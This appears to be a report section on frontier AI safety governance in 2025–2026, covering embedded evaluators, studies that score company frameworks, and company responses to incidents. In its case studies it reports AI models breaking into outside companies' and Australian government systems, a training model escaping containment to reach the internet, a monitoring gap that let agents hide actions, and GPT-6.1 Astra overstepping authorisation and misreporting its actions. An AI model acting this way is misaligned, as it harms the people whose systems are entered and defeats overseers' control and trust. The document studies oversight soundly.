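
### Evaluators inside the companies

By 2026 many evaluators thought testing a finished model shortly before release was no longer enough. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gave three reasons. A model can cause serious harm inside the company long before release, for instance by tampering with its successor. Many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which an outsider cannot examine by questioning the model. Models may also notice that they are being tested. Apollo argued that the problems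 behind the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development, so final-stage testing could not have caught them.

On 12 September 2026 Amodei pledged to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. A voluntary White House accord later that month also called for independent auditors or evaluators.

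Anthropic named its first partner within a week. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, would lead the work, and that Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards for evaluators' access or reporting, and no settled way to fund them. It would pay Accenture itself, but *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic thought pooled or government funding would be better.

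The choice of Accenture drew criticism because of its other business with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* noted that the two companies had announced a joint business group in December 2025, and that a group of evaluators had published an open letter against such commercial ties. Anthropic's rules for Risk Report reviewers exclude conflicts of interest, so Accenture would be hard to justify in that role, but those rules don't cover the embedded work.

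METR followed in October with broader rights. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access that Anthropic is developing. At the first level, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. At the second, they see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge in public. METR is at the third, where it has similar publication rights and much deeper access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is at the first and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August Risk Report.

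OpenAI announced its own programme a month later, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training in which the model learns from rewards), and plans a further test of the company's monitoring.
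- Transluce, another evaluator, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training. The main audience for its findings is OpenAI's own researchers, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* pointed out.

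METR's work at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI are the most comparable, since each group has six people inside the company. These details come from Reuters, Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
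|---|---|---|
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have | Material relevant to agreed claims, models and periods, over four months |
| What the company may withhold | Customer data, legally privileged information and, as a rule, model architecture | Information it considers infeasible or unsafe to share, or protects as intellectual property |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information as they would with a colleague | Only authorised employees whom OpenAI selects; Apollo may suggest names |
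| Publication | No company veto on findings | Two reports with independent conclusions |
| Redactions | In narrow categories fixed beforehand; METR may dispute them publicly | Confidential information, including supporting evidence; Apollo may explain the effect |

Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of partners but argued that these terms do not meet Altman's pledge of employee-level access. He also noted that OpenAI linked the programme to the White House accord without mentioning the pledge. OpenAI calls the programme a first phase, so broader access may follow, but on current terms the criticism is justified.

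These arrangements come much closer than the frameworks to meeting the regulation paper's access condition, and in some respects exceed it, because evaluators can examine a model during training. They also improve reporting. But the companies chose the evaluators and set most of the limits, and the published terms don't let an evaluator stop a training run or a release.

### Auditing a company against its own framework

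Outside compliance audits are much rarer than outside tests of models. Government institutes, METR and Apollo have tested models from leading companies. Of the three companies, only Anthropic promises in its framework to commission an outside review of whether it followed the framework. It adopted this commitment in October 2024 and kept it in version 3.4, which describes a third-party review of Anthropic's "main procedural commitments" about once a year.

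The reviewer does not judge whether Anthropic's safety decisions were good. A clean review would show, for example, that the right people had approved a Risk Report, even if the report's argument was as weak as METR found one section to be. The policy also does not require Anthropic to publish the result, so a review that found breaches might never become public.

Anthropic also relies on its own staff for scrutiny. It shares the final, unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, accepts anonymous reports of possible breaches and gives the board quarterly updates on those reports. Employees may know more than an outside auditor, but the company decides whether to tell the public about a breach.

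Embedded evaluators could narrow this gap. Anthropic says they can verify that a company is keeping its safety commitments, and METR may publish findings about the company's practices. OpenAI's pilots focus on alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Apollo, for example, will test OpenAI's claim that its models have not tried to subvert controls during internal use. That test does not check whether OpenAI's managers followed the Preparedness Framework.

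### Why the companies limit access

The companies' main reason for limiting access is security. Anthropic argues that some safety information would help malicious actors, and that evaluators with deep access can report reasoned conclusions without exposing the details. This argument is sensible for weapons instructions or weaknesses in a company's filters, but less convincing when the missing evidence is about how a company reached a decision, because publishing that would seldom help an attacker.

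Commercial confidentiality causes more conflict. According to Clubic, Anthropic usually withholds its model architecture because evaluators may work for several competing companies and it fears leaks. METR's team inside Anthropic also keeps its work from METR colleagues who collaborate with the company on other projects. But a person familiar with earlier dealings told Reuters that the information companies regard as their most valuable intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. Reuters also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had first sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, though Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

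METR proposed private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about any limits on access. Apollo insisted on the right to describe the conditions of its work. This openness lets readers see which conclusions rest on evidence the evaluator could not check, without revealing confidential information. It seems the best available answer to the companies' concern about confidentiality, as long as evaluators use the right even when it displeases the company.

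Confidentiality rules can also discourage employees from speaking. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), and one said that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account and said it remained committed to working with outside assessors. Outsiders cannot tell who is right without the underlying evidence, but the dispute makes it more troubling that the rules let OpenAI select whom Apollo may interview.

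Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. It is weakest on authority, because a bank does not choose its examiners or decide which records they may see, and its regulator can order the bank to change its behaviour.

Companies present outside evaluators as a way to develop AI safely without slowing down, but waiting for a full external review before every release would delay releases. Shevlane and colleagues suggested a minimum testing period that would apply to every company, so none would lose ground by allowing it. Embedded evaluators are another solution, because they can do much of their work while a model is still in training. They would need to be there throughout training, however, and the first pilots at OpenAI last six weeks and four months.

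## Studies that score the frameworks

Embedded evaluators can see evidence that a company keeps private, but other researchers mostly have to work from what the companies publish. Several groups have graded this published material against a rubric, a list of criteria with marks for each. These studies cover more companies in more detail than a comparison of a few clauses can. But the total scores depend heavily on what each group chose to count, and the companies have since rewritten some of the texts.

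### Grading the written policies

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, produced an unusually detailed set of scores. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria. They took the criteria from an earlier paper in which three of them, with others, had adapted risk management from industries such as aviation and nuclear power to frontier AI. The criteria fall into four dimensions, which count equally:

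- risk identification, meaning how a company finds known and unknown risks and works out how they could lead to harm;
- risk analysis and evaluation, meaning how much risk it will accept and which measurable thresholds keep it below that level;
- risk treatment, meaning its security, its safeguards and its checks that both still work;
- risk governance, meaning who decides, who can challenge the decision and who audits it.

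Scores on each criterion ranged from 0 per cent, if the company's framework did not mention it, to 100 per cent, if the company met it to the highest possible standard. A firm commitment ("we will") earned more than a tentative one ("we may consider"). Two researchers split the first round of scoring, and two others then reviewed all the scores for consistency.

Overall scores ranged from 34 per cent for Anthropic to 8 per cent for Cohere, a smaller AI developer. OpenAI scored 33 per cent and Google DeepMind 20. The table's last column combines the highest mark any company earned on each criterion.

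| Dimension | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Median of twelve | Best marks combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 26% | 32% | 22% | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 21% | 28% | 21% | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 41% | 38% | 27% | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 49% | 35% | 12% | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 34% | 33% | 20% | 18% | 54% |

Stelling and colleagues call risk analysis the weakest dimension. Risk identification has a slightly lower median, but in risk analysis even combining the companies' best marks gives only 39 per cent. No company says how likely a severe harm would have to be before it became unacceptable. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm by deaths and dollar losses but gives no probability. No company sets a proper numerical target for its safeguards either, such as blocking 99 per cent of attempts to get round them.

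Their explanation is that companies can borrow governance and security practices from older industries, whereas risk analysis for frontier AI may need methods that don't exist yet. If so, a company could improve its governance score now by copying others, but not its risk analysis score. The scores fit this explanation, since governance has both the highest combined marks and the widest gap to the median. But in 16 of the 65 criteria, the top mark went to a company outside the five that the researchers count as leading. Such companies may find it easier to make ambitious promises because they are less likely to have to keep them.

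Two of the individual criteria matter more here than the totals. No company scored above 50 per cent on whether it promised to halt development if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Anthropic scored 50 per cent even though its general pause commitment was still in force, because its wording on models already in use was weaker. All twelve companies scored zero on whether they promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference. Anthropic has since given METR that freedom, but in a separate agreement.

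These scores are for version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, version 2 of OpenAI's and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's. Google DeepMind changed its framework during the study, and several of its scores fell. For example, version 2.0 named the internal councils that could approve a release, but version 3.0 referred only to an "appropriate governance function".

Anthropic's score is the most out of date. Version 2.2 of its framework earned full marks for saying how often the company would test its models, in both time and compute, but the current version has no compute trigger. Anthropic has also added public Risk Reports and rules for outside reviewers, so its total could now be higher or lower. SaferAI updated its public ratings in July 2026, so the table does not show its latest assessment.

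METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes what the companies' policies share without scoring them. This avoids arguments about how to weight the criteria and leaves readers to judge how strong each commitment is. The approach suits a field in which frameworks have spread quickly. In *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) counted at least twelve companies with a framework by November 2025, more than double the number at the start of the year. The growth shows that companies accept the format, but it is little evidence of how far each has bound itself.

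### Grading what the companies disclosed

The promises that companies made to the White House in 2023 are broader than the frameworks. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on them. A company earned a point only if its own publications, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described.

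This is a strict test of disclosure but a weak test of compliance, because only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything about how they had kept it. A zero therefore means that the researchers did not find enough public evidence, and the company may still have kept the commitment.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, while Apple came last with 13. The groups differed widely:

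- The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent.
- The eight that signed in September 2023 averaged 45 per cent. Apple, the only other signatory, joined in July 2024.
- The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier AI safety, averaged 74 per cent, against 41 per cent for the other ten companies.

Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already matched the commitments better than later signatories' did. That seems plausible, since the White House began with the companies building the most advanced models. If so, a high score cannot show that the commitments changed anything.

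Companies scored highest, with an average of 92 per cent, on the promise to mark AI-generated audio and images so that people can recognise them. Many earned these points automatically because they made no models that generate audio or images, but the eight that did still averaged 84 per cent. Companies scored lowest on the promise to protect model weights, with an average of 17 per cent in the study's summary and 23 per cent in its results. The averages differ because Palantir, a data-analysis company, has zero in the first and full marks in the second. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft each scored 67 per cent, and most companies scored zero. Companies have good reason to keep some security details secret, so public documents are a poorer guide to this promise than to any of the others.

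The most recent broad assessment is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six domains, using 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic got a C+ overall, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. Their grades for safety frameworks were B−, C+ and C, respectively.

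The experts graded Anthropic's rewritten policy, which the index calls RSP 3.0. At the cut-off date, OpenAI's latest framework was version 2 and Google DeepMind's was version 3.1. Anthropic released version 3.4 five weeks after that date.

The experts objected strongly to the weaker pause commitments at all three companies and at Meta. One wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet Anthropic's overall grade was the same as in December 2025, before the rewrite, and Google DeepMind's was also unchanged. OpenAI fell from C+ to C, but its score of 2.28 was just below the 2.3 that corresponds to a C+. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented the report as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding. The experts' comments support that reading better than the grades do, because each grade averages six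 domains and can hide the loss of one important promise.

### The scores and the eight measures

The table compares the criteria in the three scoring studies with the measures from the 2023 papers. An entry means that a study covered the subject, not that the companies did well on it.

| Measure | Stelling and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Jointly written standards | In part: sharing information with other companies and governments | Joining a forum for shared standards | Signing international codes |
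| 2. Registration, reporting and whistleblowers | Notice to governments; protection for staff who report breaches | Information for governments; public reports | Incident reports; whistleblowing policies |
| 3. Supervisory authority | None | None | Only the company's position on regulation |
| 4. Licence | None | None | Only the company's position on regulation |
| 5. Risk assessment before deployment | Test methods, frequency and thresholds | Internal red-teaming; published evaluations | Capability tests, elicitation and trials with human users |
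| 6. Outside scrutiny | Audits; third-party checks of tests and safeguards | External red-teaming; rewards for finding flaws | Independent reviews; outside testing before release |
| 7. Deployment rules tied to risk | Release decisions, safeguards and pause policy | None | Thresholds and safeguards |
| 8. Monitoring after release | Checks on safeguards; search for new risks | In part: rewards for finding flaws | Continued monitoring; response to incidents |

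The studies overlap most with the 2023 papers on risk assessment and outside scrutiny. This agreement is not entirely independent evidence, because Stelling and colleagues included many practices from the expert survey by Schuett and colleagues, which the regulation paper had also cited.

Measures 3 and 4 have no real entries because only governments can implement them. A framework with full marks on all 65 SaferAI criteria would still be a private document that the company could rewrite. The scores therefore show how well companies regulate themselves, but not whether self-regulation is enough.

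Comparing the two requires a rubric that applies to public authorities as well as companies. Rost (2026) used one in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* to rate six ways of governing AI on six dimensions from political theory, such as accountability and legitimacy. He gave the US Food and Drug Administration's oversight of AI medical devices the top rating for accountability, because the agency receives evidence before a device goes on sale and can later withdraw its authorisation. He described the frontier companies' voluntary commitments as the weakest institutional design of the six. This is similar to the regulation paper's comparison with medicines. However, Rost was the only rater, and he says his small sample cannot separate the effects of weak institutions from the difficulty of overseeing very capable AI.

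### Why the rankings differ

| Study | Material | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stelling and colleagues | Frameworks of 2025 | 34% | 33% | 20% |
| Wang and colleagues | Disclosures to the end of 2024 | 80% | 83% | 77% (Google) |
| Future of Life Institute, overall | Evidence to June 2026 | C+ | C | C |
| Future of Life Institute, frameworks only | Evidence to June 2026 | B− | C+ | C |

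The White House study is the only one that ranks OpenAI above Anthropic, and the difference is due to one commitment, to use AI for "society's greatest challenges". Its three indicators cover research on problems such as climate change, training for students and workers, and helping the public to understand AI. OpenAI earned two of the three points and Anthropic none. Without these indicators, Anthropic would lead by 24 points to 23 out of 27. The indicators are reasonable things to ask of an AI company, but they are unrelated to whether it would release a dangerous model.

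In the SaferAI study, Anthropic leads by one point because of its governance score. It earned high governance marks for its Responsible Scaling Officer and Long-Term Benefit Trust, and OpenAI earned its marks for its Safety Advisory Group and board committee. Without governance, OpenAI would lead by about 33 per cent to 29. The total with governance is probably more useful to readers who care most about who can stop a release.

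The studies also disagree about Google DeepMind and Meta. Stelling and colleagues scored Meta at 21 per cent, one point ahead of Google DeepMind, partly because Meta describes more concretely how its models could lead to catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute's index gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a D+. The results differ mostly because the index also covers safety research, whistleblowing and harm to users.

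Yet Google DeepMind also scored higher than Meta, with a C to Meta's C−, in the frameworks domain, where the institute used SaferAI's own indicators but let reviewers choose their own weights. The reviewers credited Google DeepMind with tying its security to levels that RAND had defined, and criticised Meta's coverage of chemical and biological risks. So the same criteria can produce a different order when other people apply them.

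### How far to trust a score

Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational and say that low scores may be natural in a young field, so Anthropic's total of 34 per cent does not mean that its framework is a third as good as it ought to be. Aviation and nuclear engineers can estimate the chance of an accident from decades of records, but no such records exist for catastrophes caused by AI. A company could score better by giving a precise probability of such a catastrophe, even if it knew no more about the risk.

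The SaferAI rubric also gives higher marks for promises made in advance. A company that accepts Anthropic's case against fixing tests in advance will lose marks, even if that case is right. The SaferAI researchers partly accept this point. They think flexible wording may suit a framework that helps a company learn, but not one that regulators and the public use to hold it to account. Rewarding firm promises is appropriate for judging whether frameworks can stand in for binding rules, because accountability matters more for that purpose.

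Scores based on public documents can be too low or too high. A company may do more than it publishes, and one with a longer document can outscore a more careful competitor. Amazon, for example, earned the highest score for security measures, 74 per cent, with nearly three pages of technical detail. The Future of Life Institute tried to fill some gaps with a survey, which five of the nine companies answered. It also counted answering the survey as one of its indicators, which rewarded companies for cooperating with the institute.

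When a text is vague, its score depends heavily on the raters' judgement. In the White House study, two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 76 per cent of them before discussing the rest. Two people who each gave points at random to half the cases would agree about half the time, so the researchers' agreement was roughly midway between chance and perfect. Small gaps in the SaferAI totals deserve similar caution. If all 65 criteria had equal weight, raising three of them from 25 to 50 per cent would add just over one point, which is the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI. SaferAI had also helped to write the framework of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, which came third. SaferAI discloses this and publishes its reasoning for every mark, so readers can check it. The institute publishes its reviewers' comments but keeps their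 individual grades confidential.

Even perfect agreement among raters would not show that a company behaves well. Stelling and colleagues checked whether a framework contained a process, not whether the process worked. A company could earn marks for a capability threshold too high to catch a dangerous model, or for an audit by people without the necessary expertise. It could also break its own commitments, as they say xAI did when it released Grok 4 without the evaluation results it had promised to share.

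## What the companies did when a framework applied

Scoring a framework's text shows what a company promised, but not whether it affected the company's behavior once the promise became hard to keep. The best evidence of that is how companies acted in particular cases. For each case, this section covers what the framework required, what the company did, who found out and what followed. The record is much fuller for Anthropic and OpenAI than for Google DeepMind. Much of it is the companies' own statements, and most of the rest is reporting by journalists, often with inside sources.

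### Anthropic's first year

Anthropic listed four shortfalls when it reviewed its first year under its 2023 policy. It had finished tests three days past the three-month deadline, used weak elicitation, left the safety margin untested, and replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy without first amending the text. One reading of an ambiguous passage would have required the amendment.

Nobody outside Anthropic appears to have noticed any of this beforehand. In *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic argued that the shortfalls had posed minimal risk. It said that its staff had used the three extra days to improve the tests, that the new autonomy tasks gave a more accurate result than the old ones, and that the models were still far enough from the thresholds. This is plausible for models of that time, but only Anthropic's staff could check it.

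Anthropic changed its practice in response to one of the four shortfalls, by starting to track gaps in elicitation systematically. For the other three it changed the policy's text, for instance by moving to the six-month testing interval. It said it had learned that the policy needed more flexibility and that the company had to track its compliance better. A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* objected that a year of experience should have made firmer commitments possible, and asked, "What would cause Anthropic to make clear commitments?"

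Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing a three-day delay that it could have kept quiet about. But a company that writes its own rules can resolve a breach by loosening the rule. A regulator might also have agreed to a six-month interval, but Anthropic would have had to ask for it.

### Claude Opus 4 and the change eight days earlier

When Anthropic prepared to release Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its policy still treated inconclusive tests as a reason for stronger safeguards. All its earlier models had stayed at ASL-2, but it could not rule out that Opus 4 needed ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that in internal tests Opus 4 had done better than earlier models at advising novices on biological weapons.

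Anthropic released the model on 22 May with the ASL-3 protections in place. It called the step precautionary and provisional, and a spokesperson had told Fortune (2025) that the model might turn out to belong at ASL-2. Anthropic wrote that it had already considered the stronger protections for its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and that acting early had given it time to develop and refine them before it needed them.

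The framework very probably made a difference here. It did not stop the release, but a framework of this kind is meant to make stopping unnecessary. In October 2024 Anthropic published a non-binding plan for ASL-3 with filters that check requests and answers in real time, slower monitoring afterwards, and a procedure for handling new jailbreaks. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the protections Anthropic introduced as an implementation of the policy's standard. The company had tied the safeguards to a threshold before any model reached it, and then put them in place while the evidence was still uncertain.

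On 14 May, however, eight days before the launch, Anthropic had widened the group of insiders its ASL-3 security standard did not have to protect against. The previous policy from March, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic disclosed the change in its changelog and called it minor. Outside readers drew attention to the timing, but could not tell how many employees the new exclusion covered or whether Anthropic would have met the old standard. If Anthropic would have fallen short, the March policy would have required it to delay Opus 4 or admit a breach.

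Obsolete also complained that Anthropic had dropped its promise to define ASL-4 by the time a model reached ASL-3. A company spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and denied that the company could change its commitments at any time, citing its approval process. Anthropic later pointed out that its current policy did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4, though not the detailed warning tests. The company kept both changes and continued to sell the model.

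### Google DeepMind's late disclosures

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 without a safety report. According to Obsolete, the company published nothing for weeks, and the first report it released, in April, had little detail. Outsiders could detect this failure without a whistleblower because they could see that the report was missing.

The Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 set no deadline for publishing test results, so the delay did not clearly breach it. The relevant promises were those Google had made to governments at the White House in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024. In August 2025 about 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring its public commitments and that the model had gone through rigorous safety checks, including some by outside testers.

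The reply mostly failed to address the complaint. The parliamentarians objected that the public could not see the results when the model came out, and a company can test a model thoroughly and still publish late. Google had also described the March release as experimental, and under a voluntary promise the company decides whether a model that anyone can use counts as released. A law with a filing date would have settled that question. The letter put pressure on Google, but the parliamentarians could not compel a different answer.

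The second case is more serious. In May 2026, a Gemini model broke into the systems of three companies during a test of its cyber abilities, according to *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, a report by the San Francisco television station KTVU. Google disclosed this on 18 September, after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*.

Version 3.1 of the framework had come into force in April. An earlier version promised that the company would "aim" to tell governments about serious risks, which leaves plenty of room to decide that a contained test incident does not qualify. It is unclear when Google learned what had happened, so the four months may include time when nobody knew. Once the industry had reason to look, Anthropic disclosed a similar incident much more quickly. On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI took responsibility for the break-in at Hugging Face,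 Anthropic announced that a review of 141,000 test runs had shown that its Claude models had entered three organisations' systems.

There is no well-documented case of Google DeepMind's framework delaying a release or a training run. That may mean that no delay has been needed, that the framework works before a problem reaches the public, or that it does little to constrain the company. The public evidence does not favour any one of these explanations.

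### OpenAI's shortened tests

OpenAI's beta framework made deployment depend on test results but set no minimum time for testing. In July 2024, press reports citing employees said that OpenAI had squeezed GPT-4o's safety tests into about a week to meet a May launch date. The company conceded that the launch had been stressful for its staff but denied cutting corners.

OpenAI gave a fuller account of the testing to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that collects reports on AI companies' practices. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the company wrote that more than 100 outside red-teamers, who came from 29 countries and together spoke 45 languages, had worked on successive versions of GPT-4o for several months. Both accounts may be accurate, because outsiders can spend months trying out early versions while the formal tests of the nearly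 finished model, which is closest to the one people use, take a week.

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI's time for safety testing had fallen from months to days, as Obsolete recalled a month later. OpenAI published version 2 of its framework the same month, still with no minimum testing period, so the reported practice would not have broken either version. The case shows why Shevlane and colleagues had suggested a minimum, since a company under pressure to launch can run every required test too quickly to find much.

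Also in April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made the model agree enthusiastically with almost anything users wrote, and OpenAI withdrew the update. The company's framework did not cover this kind of harm. Days earlier, an employee had boasted that the update was the fastest the company had shipped to that model.

By the end of 2025 OpenAI, like Anthropic with Opus 4, was acting on at least one risk without waiting for proof that a model had reached the relevant capability level. Coulton (2025), a Bloomberg reporter, wrote in December that the company was planning on the assumption that new models could reach the High level, and that it was strengthening their use for cyber defence.

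### Astra and the August pause

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework barely covered such an event, because below the Critical level its safeguards mainly concern theft of model weights and misuse after release.

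Shortly afterwards OpenAI found that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. On 18 August OpenAI (2026) announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while it tested its research systems and widened its monitoring. It also kept its largest planned run on hold until it had more evidence from smaller runs about the model's behaviour. That run started on 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*.

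OpenAI cited both developments as reasons, and they are hard to separate. The framework probably explains why the company looked for a Critical capability and treated an uncertain result as urgent. But the pause also covered other models and was meant to fix the kind of weakness the incident had exposed. OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

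eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that safety monitoring during development required 20 per cent more computation. OpenAI said it would not pass the cost on directly to customers.

On 1 September OpenAI formally classified Astra as Critical, the highest level in its framework, which none of its models had reached before. Two days later it began giving selected customers access, but it limited the model's full cyber abilities to a small group. The classification therefore led OpenAI to restrict access rather than withhold the model. This resembles the tier that Anderljung and colleagues sketched in 2023 for models with some severe risks but also safe uses.

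It is harder to say whether the safeguards were good enough, and OpenAI did not need anyone outside the company to agree that they were. The Hungarian news site Origo reported in *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026) that Astra sometimes went beyond its assigned task in simulated tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, though no real system was harmed. According to the same report, OpenAI found that Astra respected more of its restrictions overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

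### The September pause

On 20 September, a research model in training got past the barriers meant to keep it off the internet and obtained limited access. This happened despite the upgrades OpenAI had made after the attack on Hugging Face (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time*). OpenAI's own monitoring caught it, according to *OpenAI自曝模型失控险情* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report on the company's later account. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, until 1 October.

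The incident prompted this restraint. No threshold in the framework had changed, and version 2 has no rule requiring training to halt after a breach of containment. Afterwards, on 28 September, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reported that the company also built a central system that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order.

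On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published the results of a pilot review that found several further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed everything affecting its production safeguards, but that the reviewers had not verified the fixes. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

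Agents had entered websites and systems of several Australian public bodies, including Services Australia and Victoria's health department. Mesazhi's *OpenAI anulon GPT-6.1 Astra për shkak të shqetësimeve të sigurisë*, an Albanian report, says that OpenAI apologised for its handling of the case, admitted that it should have shared its first findings sooner, and promised to pay for security measures.

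OpenAI later cited the September pause as an example of a decision it had to make without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the pause hurt it competitively. The company did not use the clause in its framework that allows it to relax its requirements when a rival is less careful. But the pause lasted only eleven days, and OpenAI could still use the clause during a longer one.

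### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to add GPT-6.1 Astra to ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October. On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company would not do so, and OpenAI confirmed this. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had not met the required standard for staying within what users had authorised or for telling them accurately what it had done. S2P Mag's *OpenAI abandonne GPT-6.1 Astra*, a Swiss report, repeats the *Journal*'s finding that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in some internal tests.

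This is the clearest case of a company holding back a finished product for safety reasons, but it is a poor example of a framework at work. The Preparedness Framework's thresholds cover a model's abilities, whereas OpenAI held this model back because it tended to overstep its instructions and misreport its actions. OpenAI did so under an internal standard that outsiders had not seen and that it could have set lower.

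OpenAI's November account, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), says the company holds back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra "when we need more time to meet our safety standards". Such decisions "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group, which runs the framework, and a board committee oversees them. This wording leaves open whether the group was involved in the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra.

Reporters also disagreed about how final the decision was. Sunil (2026), in *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety concerns*, described a cancellation, while Hale (2026), in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, expected a delay. OpenAI may train the underlying model further and build later products on it, so the technology has probably only been delayed, even if the name is dropped.

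Outside pressure may have contributed to the decision. It came eight days after the September incident and during disclosures about government websites, when another misbehaving product would have been especially damaging. But the reasons OpenAI gave match the test results it described, and no authority had ordered it to stop.

### Anthropic's delays in 2026

Anthropic also held models back in 2026. In October its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on X that the company had withheld its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*, which quotes him, points out that he first made this argument months afterward.

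On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first phase in which a model learns from a very large body of text. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company would use the time to protect its weights better and improve alignment, was moving more than 100 further employees to such work, and had already found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Amodei considered six weeks a substantial delay because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. According to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, Anthropic may extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory, and will meanwhile continue smaller-scale research. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier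 model for research on more capable successors.

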